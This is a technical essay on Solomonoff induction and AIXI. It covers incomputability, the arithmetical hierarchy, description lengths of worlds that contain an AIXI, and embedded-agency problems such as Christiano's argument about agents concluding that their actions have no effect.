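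1. Consider adding no ones, one 1, two 1s and so on to the sequence so far. For all these cases in parallel, approximate M's probability that the next bit is another 1.
2. As soon as one of these probabilities rises above 1/2, add that number of ones, followed by a 0.
3. Go back to step 1.

The search in step 1 always succeeds, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable, and M would eventually predict the ones. So the procedure produces an infinite computable sequence with infinitely many of these zeros. M gives each of these zeros a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than one bit on each. Its total loss is therefore infinite, which contradicts dominance.

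This contrarian waits until it has confirmed that M predicts a 1 before it outputs a 0, so it doesn't need M's prediction at every step. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's original 1963 argument already covered this case. Putnam required only that one could compute how many more confirming observations would bring the probability above 1/2, not that the method be fully computable.

The true contrarian world for M is still well defined, because M gives a definite probability at every step and the world outputs the less likely bit. But no program can produce this infinite sequence, because M loses at least one bit on every prediction, while its total loss on the output of an L-bit program is limited to about L bits. The contrarian world therefore has infinite description length, although every finite part of its output has a program. By contrast, the world that samples from M needs only a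 few instructions.

A world that depends on M's predictions can still have a finite description length. For example, a world might always output the bit to which M assigns the higher probability. On a universal machine where the one-bit program 0 prints zeros forever and any program beginning with 1 runs normally, the all-zeros sequence has a weight of at least 1/2, and M always assigns the higher probability to another 0. This world therefore outputs only zeros, and its description length is one bit. A rule that refers to M makes the description length infinite only if no program produces the same data.

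### The arithmetical hierarchy

Lower semicomputable and limit computable quantities are both incomputable, but to different degrees. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks these degrees. It classifies yes-or-no questions by how many times one must alternate between "there is" and "for every" to state them in terms of facts a program can check.

"Does this program halt?" means "Is there a number of steps after which it has halted?" This question is in the class Σ₁ because it needs a single "there is", and we can confirm a yes by running the program. "Does this program run forever?" means "For every number of steps, is it still running?" This question is in the class Π₁, and we can only confirm a no. "Does this program print infinitely many bits?" means "For every n, is there a number of steps after which the program has printed n bits?" This question is in Π₂, where "for every" comes before "there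 is". In Σ₂, the order is reversed.

Questions in both Σ₁ and Π₁ form the class Δ₁, and a program can always answer them. Questions in both Σ₂ and Π₂ form Δ₂, the limit computable class. A program could answer these too if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Hutter's 2005 article includes a proof of this for numerical quantities. The program can use the oracle to check whether its estimates will ever again move by more than a chosen amount, and stop when they won't.

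Leike and Hutter classify several versions of M by asking whether the value is greater than a given number q:

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ (lower semicomputable) | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| Normalised M | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| M without programs that stop producing output | Π₂ | Δ₃ |

They also prove that none of these results can be improved, although for the last row the proof covers only certain universal machines.

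Normalised M is a true measure, but it is no longer lower semicomputable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length now add up to 1, so lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the last. A program that could approximate all of them from below could therefore calculate each one to any accuracy, which Putnam's argument rules out.

A more thorough repair is to remove every program that eventually stops producing output. This requires knowing which programs print forever, which is the Π₂ question above. On the machines that Leike and Hutter construct, no program can even produce estimates that converge to the resulting probabilities. M is much easier to approximate because it keeps the programs that stop.

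### Is an incomputable predictor a useful ideal?

In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg argues that Levin's wider class doesn't answer Putnam. M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, but this doesn't make it the best possible prediction method. A prediction method has to give probabilities for the next bit, and M's are only limit computable. If we count M as a method anyway, we should also count every other limit computable predictor, and M is not the best of these. With a small tolerance for near ties, M's contrarian sequence is limit computable, so another predictor in the group gets every bit right while M keeps predicting badly.

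Sterkenburg concludes that the compromise "undershoots the one requirement and overshoots the other". M isn't computable, and its hypothesis class is wider than the class of computable measures it was supposed to cover. If computability doesn't matter, a mixture of the computable measures alone would be simpler and have no missing probability.

The overshoot seems harmless, since M still learns every computable pattern, as Putnam's first condition requires. The lack of computability is more serious, because anyone using M has to stop improving the estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and a contrarian program can defeat it. If no program can make that decision, it is hard to see how anyone could follow the method.

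Leike and Hutter think that an ideal doesn't have to be computable, but should at least be limit computable. Ordinary computers can't approximate an ideal any higher in the hierarchy, so it couldn't guide practical work. M's predictions are limit computable. Solomonoff was more optimistic, and wrote in *Algorithmic Probability* that M's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

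Sterkenburg replies that the advice to approximate the universal predictor M gives almost no guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and time limit. He adds that no approximation learns every computable pattern, which was M's main advantage.

Legg's short predictor partly answers this objection. It is guaranteed to learn every sequence that a program can produce within the time limit, and a higher limit lets it learn more. This makes M a reasonable description of what predictors approach as they get more computing time. We still can't tell from this which approximation will do best on a small amount of data, and Sterkenburg's criticism still holds in that case.

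## Why does AIXI have no finite program?

No program can make all of AIXI's choices, because AIXI must always take the best action, however small its advantage over the next best. AIXI's expectations are already as hard to compute as M's predictions, and comparing the expectations for different actions exactly is harder still. A world in which anyone can consult an AIXI therefore has no program either, and its description length is infinite.

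### Ties between actions

Planning can be incomputable even for an agent that knows which computable world it is in. Suppose the agent has to press one of two buttons, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. Button A gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Button B gives the same rewards, plus an extra 1/2 in the cycle when a certain program halts. The world is computable because it only runs the program for one step per cycle. B is better if the program ever halts, and otherwise the buttons are equally good. If the agent breaks ties by pressing A, its choice reveals whether the program halts, which no program can compute in every case.

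An agent that accepts a small loss doesn't have this problem. It can run the program for seven steps before it chooses. If the program hasn't halted by then, the bonus is worth less than 1% of the highest possible total reward, and the agent can press either button.

AIXI doesn't know which world it is in, so it must estimate the value of each action from the mixture ξ. This value is the expected future reward, scaled to between 0 and 1. On the better of two definitions, discussed below, values are limit computable, like M's predictions. If action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.5, a program's estimates will eventually put A ahead for good. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the lead may keep switching forever. AIXI's policy is the rule that gives an action for every history. Leike and Hutter show that the need to detect exact ties can raise this policy one level in the arithmetical hierarchy,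 from Δ₂ to Δ₃.

A small tolerance helps here too. A program could keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by some margin. Since the estimates converge, the program will change its choice only finitely many times and settle on an action whose value is within that margin of the best. If the margins in successive cycles are ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, the total loss is at most ε. The resulting policy is near-optimal and limit computable.

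### Worlds that stop

Some of the environments in ξ may stop producing percepts, and the two definitions of value treat them differently. Hutter's 2005 book uses the iterative value function, which fixes a final cycle m, averages the total reward over histories that reach cycle m, and then lets m grow. This leaves out all the rewards from a history that stops earlier. The recursive value function counts each reward when the agent receives it, even if the percepts stop afterwards.

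Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while action B gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. A's value is 100 times B's under the recursive value function but zero under the iterative one, so an agent using the iterative one takes B. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever and point out that such an agent does not maximise its expected reward.

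The recursive value is also easier to approximate from below, because looking further ahead can only add rewards. In the iterative case, looking further ahead may also remove rewards, because more histories turn out to stop. Whether a history continues forever is a Π₂ question, like whether a program prints forever.

### How incomputable is AIXI's policy?

Leike and Hutter's results for an AIXI with an infinite lifetime and discounted rewards are as follows:

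| Value function | Policy | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Optimal | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard |
| Recursive | Near-optimal | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Σ₁-hard |
| Iterative | Optimal | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard |
| Iterative | Near-optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard |

An upper bound means at least one policy of this kind is no higher in the hierarchy than the given class. The upper bounds hold on every universal machine. A lower bound means the policy is at least as hard to compute as every question in the class. For example, if we could look up the actions of a Σ₁-hard policy, we could find out whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter prove these lower bounds only for universal machines they construct for the purpose.

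The proof of the Σ₁ bound gives weight 1/2 to a special world and 1/8 to the ordinary mixture ξ. The special world behaves like ξ until the agent has observed some number of ones followed by a zero, and this number identifies a program. Action A then gives reward 1/2 forever. After action B, the world runs the program until it halts and then gives reward 1 forever, so it never produces another percept if the program doesn't halt. The correct action is therefore B if the program halts and A if it doesn't. The special world gives the correct action a lead of 1/4 in value, and ξ can reduce that lead by at most 1/8. This leaves a lead of at least 1/8, so any policy that is always within 1/9 of the optimum must choose the correct action.

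The upper and lower bounds don't always match. Leike and Hutter say in summary that AIXI is not limit computable. For the iterative value function, this follows on the machines they construct, because no limit computable policy is Π₂-hard. For the recursive value function, the bounds in the table leave the question open, because a limit computable policy can be Σ₁-hard. Accordingly, in the abstract of the journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter claim matching lower bounds only "in most cases".

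The argument about description length relies on a weaker result, that no program computes an optimal policy for AIXI. This result holds on every universal machine and for both value functions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves it by contradiction. If a program did compute such a policy, we could write an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what this program would do, and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. The environment is computable, so AIXI gives it a positive weight, say 1/1000.

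AIXI follows its policy, receives no reward, and learns to expect none from continuing. Eventually it values its own policy at less than 1/1000. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so the environment's weight is still at least 1/1000, and a different action is worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore take a different action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy. The proof applies to every optimal policy, so no rule for breaking ties can make AIXI computable.

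### From incomputable choices to infinite length

Imagine a world that consists of a box with an AIXI inside. Someone outside types in percepts, and after each one the box returns AIXI's next action. For an agent that has to predict the box, the typed percepts are its own actions, and AIXI's actions are what it observes. The box has infinite description length for the following reasons:

1. Every deterministic world in the hypothesis class is computable, provided that it never stops. The class only requires that a program can approximate a world's probabilities from below. But in a deterministic world, the true next percept has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. A program can approximate the probabilities of all possible percepts in parallel until one of them rises above 1/2, and that percept must be the next one.
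2. A program for the box would compute AIXI's policy. To find AIXI's action after any history, we would run the program, type in the percepts from that history and read the last output.
3. No program computes AIXI's policy.
4. No program therefore produces the responses of the box, so the box is not in the hypothesis class.
5. A world without a program has infinite description length by convention, and its prior weight is zero.

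The convention in the last step fits with feeding random bits to the universal machine. An infinitely long table of actions could describe AIXI's policy completely. Random bits match the first n bits of this table with probability 2^−n, so they match the whole table with probability zero.

Adding noise to the box wouldn't put it in the class. Suppose it returned AIXI's action with probability 0.9 and a different action otherwise. Leike and Hutter use the fact that any lower semicomputable probability measure is computable. If the noisy box were in the class, a program could calculate its probabilities and find AIXI's action by picking the one with probability 0.9, but AIXI is incomputable.

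*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a shorter version of the argument, which is that AIXI is outside its own environment class because it is incomputable. This reason is incomplete, because M is incomputable too and still belongs to its own class. M belongs because a semimeasure can be lower semicomputable without being computable. A policy such as AIXI can't be, because it has to name one action for each history. A program that could eventually confirm every correct action could also rule out all the others, and so would compute the policy.

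### A short definition is not a short program

If AIXI's one-line equation has 200 symbols and each takes 8 bits, the definition is 1,600 bits long. A short program can print these symbols, but it can't carry out the calculation they describe, which includes a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". The universal prior assigns weight only to programs, so a short definition doesn't raise AIXI's weight.

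We could instead weight each hypothesis by the length of its shortest definition in some formal language. AIXI would then have a finite length and a positive weight. But a predictor using this prior would be outside its own class. If the language could define this predictor, it could also define the predictor's contrarian world. That world would have a positive weight, so the predictor would have to learn it, which is impossible.

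Stronger machines have the same limitation with respect to their own versions of AIXI. A program with an oracle that answers every Σ₂ question could compute the recursive version of ordinary AIXI, because that version's policy is in Δ₃. Its description length is therefore finite on a machine with this oracle. However, by the same proof as before, no program with this oracle can compute an AIXI that considers every such program.

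AIXI's infinite length therefore comes from a mismatch in computability between the agent and its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a later version of AIXI, built with a different kind of oracle, is exactly as incomputable as the environments in its class.

### Finite lifetimes

An AIXI with a fixed, finite lifetime does have a program. Suppose it runs for ten cycles, with two possible actions and two possible percepts. It can encounter at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, so a 1,023-bit table can store its policy. This table exists even if nobody knows its contents. A computable world that runs this AIXI for ten cycles therefore has a finite description length and a positive prior probability.

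Finite-lifetime AIXI is incomputable in the sense that no program can produce the right table for every lifetime m it is given as input. Leike and Hutter treat finite-lifetime AIXI as a function from lifetimes to policies because the table for a single lifetime is trivially computable.

A finite table can also approximate an AIXI with an infinite lifetime. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider an agent that stores AIXI's first k actions for every possible history and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If each reward counts half as much as the one before and there are two possible percepts, a table for seven cycles has 127 entries. In every environment, the agent's expected total reward is within 0.01 of AIXI's on a scale from 0 to 1. But this total is counted from the first cycle. The agent may do very badly after the seventh, so its policy is not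 near-optimal in the sense used in the table of bounds, which requires a small loss after every history.

### Which universal machine defines AIXI?

AIXI's description length depends on two universal machines. We measure the length relative to the first, and changing that machine can't make an infinite length finite. The second determines the weights in ξ, so changing it gives us a different AIXI with a different policy. Leike and Hutter show that the choice of this second machine can control almost everything AIXI does.

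"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. This prior gives a high weight to a world that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this world and ξ make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights.

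The strength of the prior depends on a number ε. With ε = 0.01, the weight of the punishing world stays at about 99%, and departing from the policy is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.01, so requiring a short translator for this would not exclude it. The translator that lets an ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs has to include the chosen policy and ε, so it is also short if both are simple. Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

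For a fixed lifetime, the choice of machine matters even more. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs begin with one random bit for each cycle of AIXI's life. Each bit determines whether the machine reverses the agent's action in that cycle before the environment receives it. All patterns of reversals have equal weight, so on average no action is better than any other. Every policy is then optimal, including always choosing 0, so a very short program can serve as an AIXI for that lifetime.

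An AIXI with an infinite lifetime still has no computable policy, because the proof of this covers every universal machine. A dogmatic AIXI follows the chosen policy only while it expects enough reward. After a long enough run of zero rewards it may do something else, and no program can compute everything it would do then. The box in the earlier argument still has infinite description length, since the person outside can type in as many zeros as they like.

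However, a particular world may never put AIXI in that position. Suppose a deterministic, computable world always gives a reward of 0.5 to an agent that follows the chosen policy. With a small enough ε, a dogmatic AIXI will follow the policy in this world forever. A program that runs the policy in place of AIXI then produces the same data. So although this world contains an AIXI, its description length is at most the length of its other rules plus the length of the policy and a constant.

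A world that contains AIXI has an infinite description length only if no program produces the same data, as with a rule that refers to M. The box meets this condition because the person outside can test AIXI on any history. A world with a single course of events meets it only if the actions AIXI actually takes there lead to data that no program can generate. The condition can fail even without a dogmatic prior. If a world rewards one button and AIXI eventually presses that button forever, its actions form a computable sequence, and a short program may describe them.

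## How many bits does a self-model cost over a finite history?

Any finite stretch of behaviour has a finite description, because we can always write it down. M therefore needs only finitely many bits to describe a world containing an AIXI up to any given moment, even if the world's full description is infinitely long. If the full description is infinite, the number of bits M needs grows without limit as the history gets longer. For a sequence of bits, this growth can be extremely slow or as fast as one bit per step, but no computable predictor ever does much better than M.

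### Measuring the cost of a history

M's total log loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x) bits, which *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, 2017) calls the a priori complexity of x. It never falls as the string gets longer, because M can't give a string more probability than it gives any of the string's prefixes. For a string of n bits, it is at most n plus a constant, because M's class includes the hypothesis that every bit is a fair coin flip, which gives the string a probability of 2^−n.

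The number of bits needed is also at most K(x) plus a constant. It can be lower than K(x), because a program that prints exactly x has to specify where x ends, while M(x) also counts programs that print x and then continue. For example, a string of n zeros needs at most a fixed number of bits however large n is, but K(x) has to include the bits that specify n. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that the difference is at most K(n) plus a constant, where n is the length of x. When n is about a million, K(n) is at most about 29 bits plus a constant.

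An AIXI that lives for ten cycles, with two actions and two percepts, has a policy table of 1,023 bits. A predictor that receives the percepts as input, as ξ does, only has to predict the ten actions that AIXI actually takes, and encoding them takes at most 10 bits plus a constant. The predictor doesn't have to identify the whole table, because every table that agrees with the observed actions contributes to its predictions.

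### A bounded cost means a computable sequence

M's probability for the first n symbols of an infinite sequence can only fall or stay the same as n grows, so it approaches a limit. This limit is positive if and only if the sequence is computable. Equivalently, the cost in bits stays below some fixed number for every n if and only if a program can print the sequence. Shen and colleagues prove this in their textbook, and Levin proved a similar theorem about program lengths in his 1971 dissertation.

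One direction is just dominance. If a program of L bits prints the sequence, the cost never exceeds L plus a constant.

For the other direction, we have to construct a program, given that the limit is positive. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) gives a short argument that works here. Suppose the limit is 0.001.

1. Choose a number between half the limit and the limit, such as 0.0006.
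2. M's probabilities fall towards 0.001, so some beginning of the sequence has a probability below 0.0012. Store this beginning in the program.
3. Approximate from below M's probabilities for the two strings that are one bit longer. Output the bit whose string reaches 0.0006 first, then repeat this step.

The correct string always reaches 0.0006, because its probability is at least 0.001. The wrong string never does, because if it did, the two strings would have a total probability of at least 0.0012, which is more than the probability of the stored beginning.

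The program only needs to contain a suitable beginning, which exists even though we may not be able to find it. Levin says of a similar proof that an intuitionist, who accepts only constructive proofs, would say that the program "cannot but exist".

At most 1,024 infinite sequences never need more than 10 bits, which means that every beginning of such a sequence has a probability of at least 1/1,024. If there were 1,025, we could take beginnings of the same length, long enough that they all differed, and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

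A deterministic world that never stops has infinite description length exactly when the description length of its history so far grows without limit, but this growth can be arbitrarily slow. In *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) dilute a sequence by inserting 2 zeros after its first bit, 4 after its second, 8 after its third and so on. If the original sequence is incomputable, so is the diluted one. But the first 2^20 bits (about a million) contain only 19 bits of the original, so describing them takes at most 19 bits plus a constant. Longer runs of zeros would make the description length grow even more slowly.

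### The halting sequence

The halting sequence is Turing's incomputable string, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. We can recover its first 2^20 bits, over a million, from a count of how many of the first 2^20 programs halt. We run all these programs in parallel until that many have halted, and then we know that the others never will. The count is between 0 and 2^20, so it takes 21 bits to write down.

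This is an example of Barzdins's lemma, which Janis Barzdins proved in 1968. The lemma applies to every sequence for which a program can eventually confirm each 1, even if it can never confirm a 0. Given n, a program of at most log₂ n bits plus a constant can output the first n bits of such a sequence. The lemma also appears in Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*.

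A program that isn't given n has to specify it as well. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, proves that for some of these sequences, the length of the shortest program repeatedly reaches about 2 log₂ n bits as n grows. For n = 2^20, that would be about 40 bits. The number of bits needed under M grows more slowly because the description doesn't have to include the string's exact length. We can round n up to the next power of two, 2^k, and describe only k and the number of ones in the first 2^k bits. This takes about log₂ n bits, plus far fewer bits for k.

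Recovering the sequence from the count takes an extremely long time because we have to wait for the slowest program that halts. Barzdins also proved that, for at least one sequence of this kind, the description needs at least some fixed fraction of n bits if the decoding has to finish within any computable time limit.

### Chaitin's halting probability

Gregory Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program is chosen by flipping coins. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Describing the first n binary digits of Ω takes about n bits, so describing the first 2^20 digits takes about a million.

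Suppose Ω begins with the binary digits 0.1011, so it is between 0.6875 and 0.75. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^−|p| to a total whenever a program p halts. The total rises towards Ω, so it eventually reaches 0.6875. If another program of up to four bits halted after that, it would add at least 0.0625 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω. We can therefore use the first four digits of Ω to determine which programs of up to four bits halt.

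In the same way, we can use the first n digits of Ω to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. We can then list their outputs and print a string that isn't on the list. The shortest program for this string has more than n bits, but we produced it from those n digits and a fixed set of instructions, so the digits can't have a description much shorter than n bits.

This argument is about program length, which may exceed the code length under M by up to about K(n). A theorem by Claus-Peter Schnorr and Levin removes this gap, because it implies that the code length of the first n digits under M is always within a constant of n. Rodney Downey and Denis Hirschfeldt's textbook *Algorithmic Randomness and Complexity* covers this area.

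Ω and the halting sequence contain the same information, since a program that could look up either one could compute the other. The first 20 bits of Ω determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt. The halting sequence uses about two million bits to record the same information, one for each string of that length or less, so it is highly redundant, while Ω has almost no redundancy. Two sequences can therefore be equally hard to compute even though their first n bits take very different numbers of bits to describe.

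### The contrarian world

M gives each bit of its contrarian world a probability of at most 1/2, so M(x) is at most 2^−n after n steps. Encoding the history with M therefore takes at least n bits, and the shortest program that outputs it has at least n bits minus a constant. Encoding any n-bit string with M takes at most n bits plus a constant, so this history is within a constant of the maximum. One English sentence can describe the world, but encoding its first million steps with M takes about a million bits.

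M does learn in this world that it can't do better than guessing. Suppose the fair-coin hypothesis guarantees that M's total loss after n steps never exceeds n + 20 bits. M loses at least one bit at every step, so the losses above one bit can add up to at most 20 bits over the whole infinite sequence. Giving the true bit a probability of 0.4 instead of 1/2 adds 0.32 bits of loss, so M can do this at most 62 times. M's probabilities must therefore converge to 1/2. By the theorem of Schnorr and Levin, the sequence also passes every test in Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, even though a rule completely determines it.

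A world may also contradict M only at certain steps and output 0 at the rest. The table gives the description length of the first 2^20 bits, up to a constant.

| Steps at which the world contradicts M | Cost |
|---|---|
| Every step | 1,048,576 bits |
| Every tenth step | 104,857 bits |
| Every hundredth step | 10,485 bits |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 21 bits |

Over a finite history, a self-model takes at least one bit for each step at which the world contradicts M, because M loses at least one bit each time. The total exceeds the number of such steps by at most a constant, because a single computable hypothesis flips a coin at these steps and outputs 0 at the rest. All four worlds have infinite description length, but over a million steps the last one takes hardly more bits than a computable world.

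### Could another predictor do better?

No computable predictor avoids a loss of one bit per step. This is the main reply to the objection that such a loss seems to be a serious failure for a universal predictor. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor plus a constant.

Suppose we replace M with a computable predictor P whose program, including a model of itself, is 500 bits long. However long the history is, P's total log loss can be lower than M's by at most 500 bits plus a constant. In M's contrarian world, M loses at least a million bits in a million steps, so P must lose at least 999,500 bits minus a constant. That is almost one bit per prediction, which is about what P would lose by always giving 0 and 1 equal probability.

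Only an incomputable predictor can outperform M by an ever-growing amount. A predictor that could look up M's probabilities would predict the contrarian world perfectly. Similarly, a hypothesis that contains an AIXI would predict AIXI's actions perfectly, but no program can generate its predictions.

Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method is certain to succeed in every world, but hoped to show that induction succeeds whenever any method does. M comes close to this when compared only with computable predictors, although M itself isn't computable.

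M can also predict much better than every computable predictor. A computable predictor with a low total loss could be used to compress the data to about as many bits as it loses, and to decompress them within a computable time limit. Barzdins's result on time limits shows that at least one sequence can't be compressed this way. On that sequence, every computable predictor loses at least some fixed fraction of a bit per step on average, while M loses only about log₂ n bits in total over n steps.

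The reply seems right for long histories but weaker for short ones. A 500-bit self-model might predict 400 steps perfectly while M loses nearly 400 bits, and the bound would still hold.

The bound also limits only the total loss, not the loss on any particular part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that M can fail to learn this repetition, although the normalised version of M always learns it. M's total loss is still at most n/2 bits plus a constant, so M must offset any continuing losses on the even bits by doing better than chance on the odd ones. This could matter if AIXI's actions are incomputable but have simple consequences that we want to predict.

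### How quickly does the cost of AIXI's actions grow?

If AIXI has two possible actions, predicting its choices takes at most one bit per cycle plus a constant. If the actions and percepts together form a computable sequence, the total number of bits stays bounded. None of the works discussed so far shows where AIXI usually falls between these extremes. Its place in the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't determine this either, since the halting sequence and Ω have the same place but take very different numbers of bits to predict.

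There are some reasons to expect a self-model to need few bits in ordinary worlds. The number of bits stays bounded if AIXI eventually settles on one action. M's best guesses are similarly easy to predict on any computable sequence. By Hutter's convergence result, they are all correct from some point on, so a program could print them even though M is incomputable.

Occasional exceptions add few bits to the description. If AIXI follows a simple policy except in 10 of its first 2^20 cycles, specifying each exception takes a 20-bit position, or about 200 bits in total. A single exception can still be very surprising when it happens. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that on a computable sequence, M's probability for the wrong bit at step n is at most about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most values of n near 2^20, that is at most about one in a million,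 times the constant.

Even AIXI's incomputable choices may take few bits to predict. On the machine from Leike and Hutter's proof of the Σ₁ bound, AIXI's actions reveal which programs halt. If we could reset this AIXI after each question and asked it about the first 2^20 programs in turn, its answers would be the halting sequence for those programs, which can be described in only about 21 bits plus a constant.

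A self-model can also take as much as one bit per cycle to describe. Leike and Hutter give a machine that makes all actions equally good for a fixed lifetime. On it, an AIXI that breaks ties by always choosing 0 takes a constant number of bits to describe, while one that follows the digits of Ω takes about one bit per cycle. Both are optimal, so the length of the description can depend entirely on how AIXI breaks ties.

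## What goes wrong when the world contains AIXI?

An AIXI that shares its world with another AIXI is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict that world, although it may still do well there. Critics have also argued that an AIXI-like agent might destroy its own computer or decide that its actions have no effect. Most of these other failures would also affect computable approximations of AIXI, which have finite descriptions, so infinite description length can't be their cause.

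### Two AIXIs in one world

Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. In each round, both players show heads or tails at the same time. The first gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Each player is part of the other's environment.

Both environments are outside the players' hypothesis class. The proof that no program computes AIXI's policy carries over to this game. If a program could predict the second AIXI, a computable opponent could use it to win every round, and switch to showing heads forever if the AIXI ever departed from the program's prediction. The AIXI would eventually depart from it, so the program would be wrong. The same argument works for the first player.

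Small hypothesis classes can avoid this problem. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the class contains a best reply. Each player therefore has a grain of truth, but only in one known game and against a few simple strategies. AIXI's class includes every computable opponent, and no program can compute the best reply to a class that broad.

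*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists problems that can arise when the true world is outside an agent's hypothesis class. The agent may switch between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may not match the observed frequencies, and it may misidentify causes. AIXI's log loss still exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most a constant, but this doesn't guarantee good actions. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know whether AIXI performs well in such a world.

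A false hypothesis can sometimes still predict correctly. Suppose two identical AIXIs repeat a prisoner's dilemma and break ties in the same way. They receive the same percepts, so they always take the same action. A very short program can predict the other player's action by copying the agent's own, which it receives as input. The program is wrong about what would happen if only one player changed its choice, but it correctly predicts every percept that either player actually gets. An AIXI that gives this program enough weight will cooperate because it expects cooperation in return, and so will its twin. But if both defect from the start, the hypothesis that the other player always defects fits the data equally well, so they could keep defecting.

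### Can physics replace the agent's choices?

No computer can run AIXI, so critics usually consider an approximation on a physical machine. Paul Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, imagined one running inside an indestructible box, with one wire for its inputs and another for its outputs. The universe outside has a short description that the agent can discover. It then has two models that predict its inputs perfectly:

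- Model 1 puts the agent's outputs on the output wire and calculates everything else from physics.
- Model 2 ignores the agent's outputs and calculates everything from physics, including what the computer in the box sends down the wire.

Model 1 needs extra instructions for where and when to set the voltage on the output wire. Christiano assumes that these take about 10,000 bits, so Model 2 has about 10^3010 times as much weight.

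In Model 2, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer any action. Its choice then depends on other models, many of which are much shorter than Model 1. Christiano's Model 3 is the same as Model 2, except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs one particular string of 19 bits. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, Model 3 is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. The agent would try the string, not get the large reward, and move on to a similar model with a different string. There are far too many such models to test, so its behaviour would be more or less arbitrary.

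Model 2 depends on the agent being computable. A program that simulates the universe can also simulate the computer in the box, so it needs no extra length to produce the agent's outputs. If the box contained a true AIXI, which is incomputable, no program could calculate its response to every input. Model 2 would then have infinite length unless the outputs AIXI actually produced happened to be computable. Model 1 would still be finite, because it receives the outputs and doesn't have to calculate them. Christiano's conclusion would therefore not apply to a true AIXI.

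However, this protection might take a long time to start working. Over a finite history, a version of Model 2 can contain a description of AIXI's past outputs, and this version remains shorter than Model 1 until the description needs more than 10,000 bits. If each output adds one bit to the description, this takes 10,000 cycles. If the description needs only log₂ n bits after n cycles, it takes 2^10,000 cycles.

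A computable agent would have a different problem with Model 2. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that Model 2 simulates the agent, which is itself running Model 2, so the simulations never end. Christiano had considered a related possibility, in which the agent can easily check that Model 1 gives the right bits on the output wire but has time to check only a few of Model 2's. If the agent treats each of 20,000 unchecked bits as a coin flip, Model 2 loses 20,000 bits, twice its original advantage, and Model 1 becomes more probable.

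Christiano doubts that this would save the agent. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics produces all the outputs, and wouldn't halve it for every bit left unchecked. People can't simulate their own brains, but many still believe that brains obey physical laws. The agent might also be able to observe its own hardware. If it saw the signals that determine the voltage on the wire, Model 1 would no longer explain much that Model 2 didn't.

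### Do models without influence cancel out?

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, made two objections in a comment on Christiano's post. One is that actions are "free" in AIXI, because environments receive them as input. For example, if a device repeats the agent's outputs, a program that models the device by copying its input is far shorter than one that physically simulates the agent.

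This is right for the repeating device, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano. The 10,000 bits in his argument describe how the outputs connect to the universe, and a program that is given the outputs still needs that description. Another commenter suggested that a program that has already located the input wire, as Model 2 must, might need few extra bits to locate the output wire. Christiano agreed that this would substantially reduce the number of bits, but thought that enough would remain for the argument to work.

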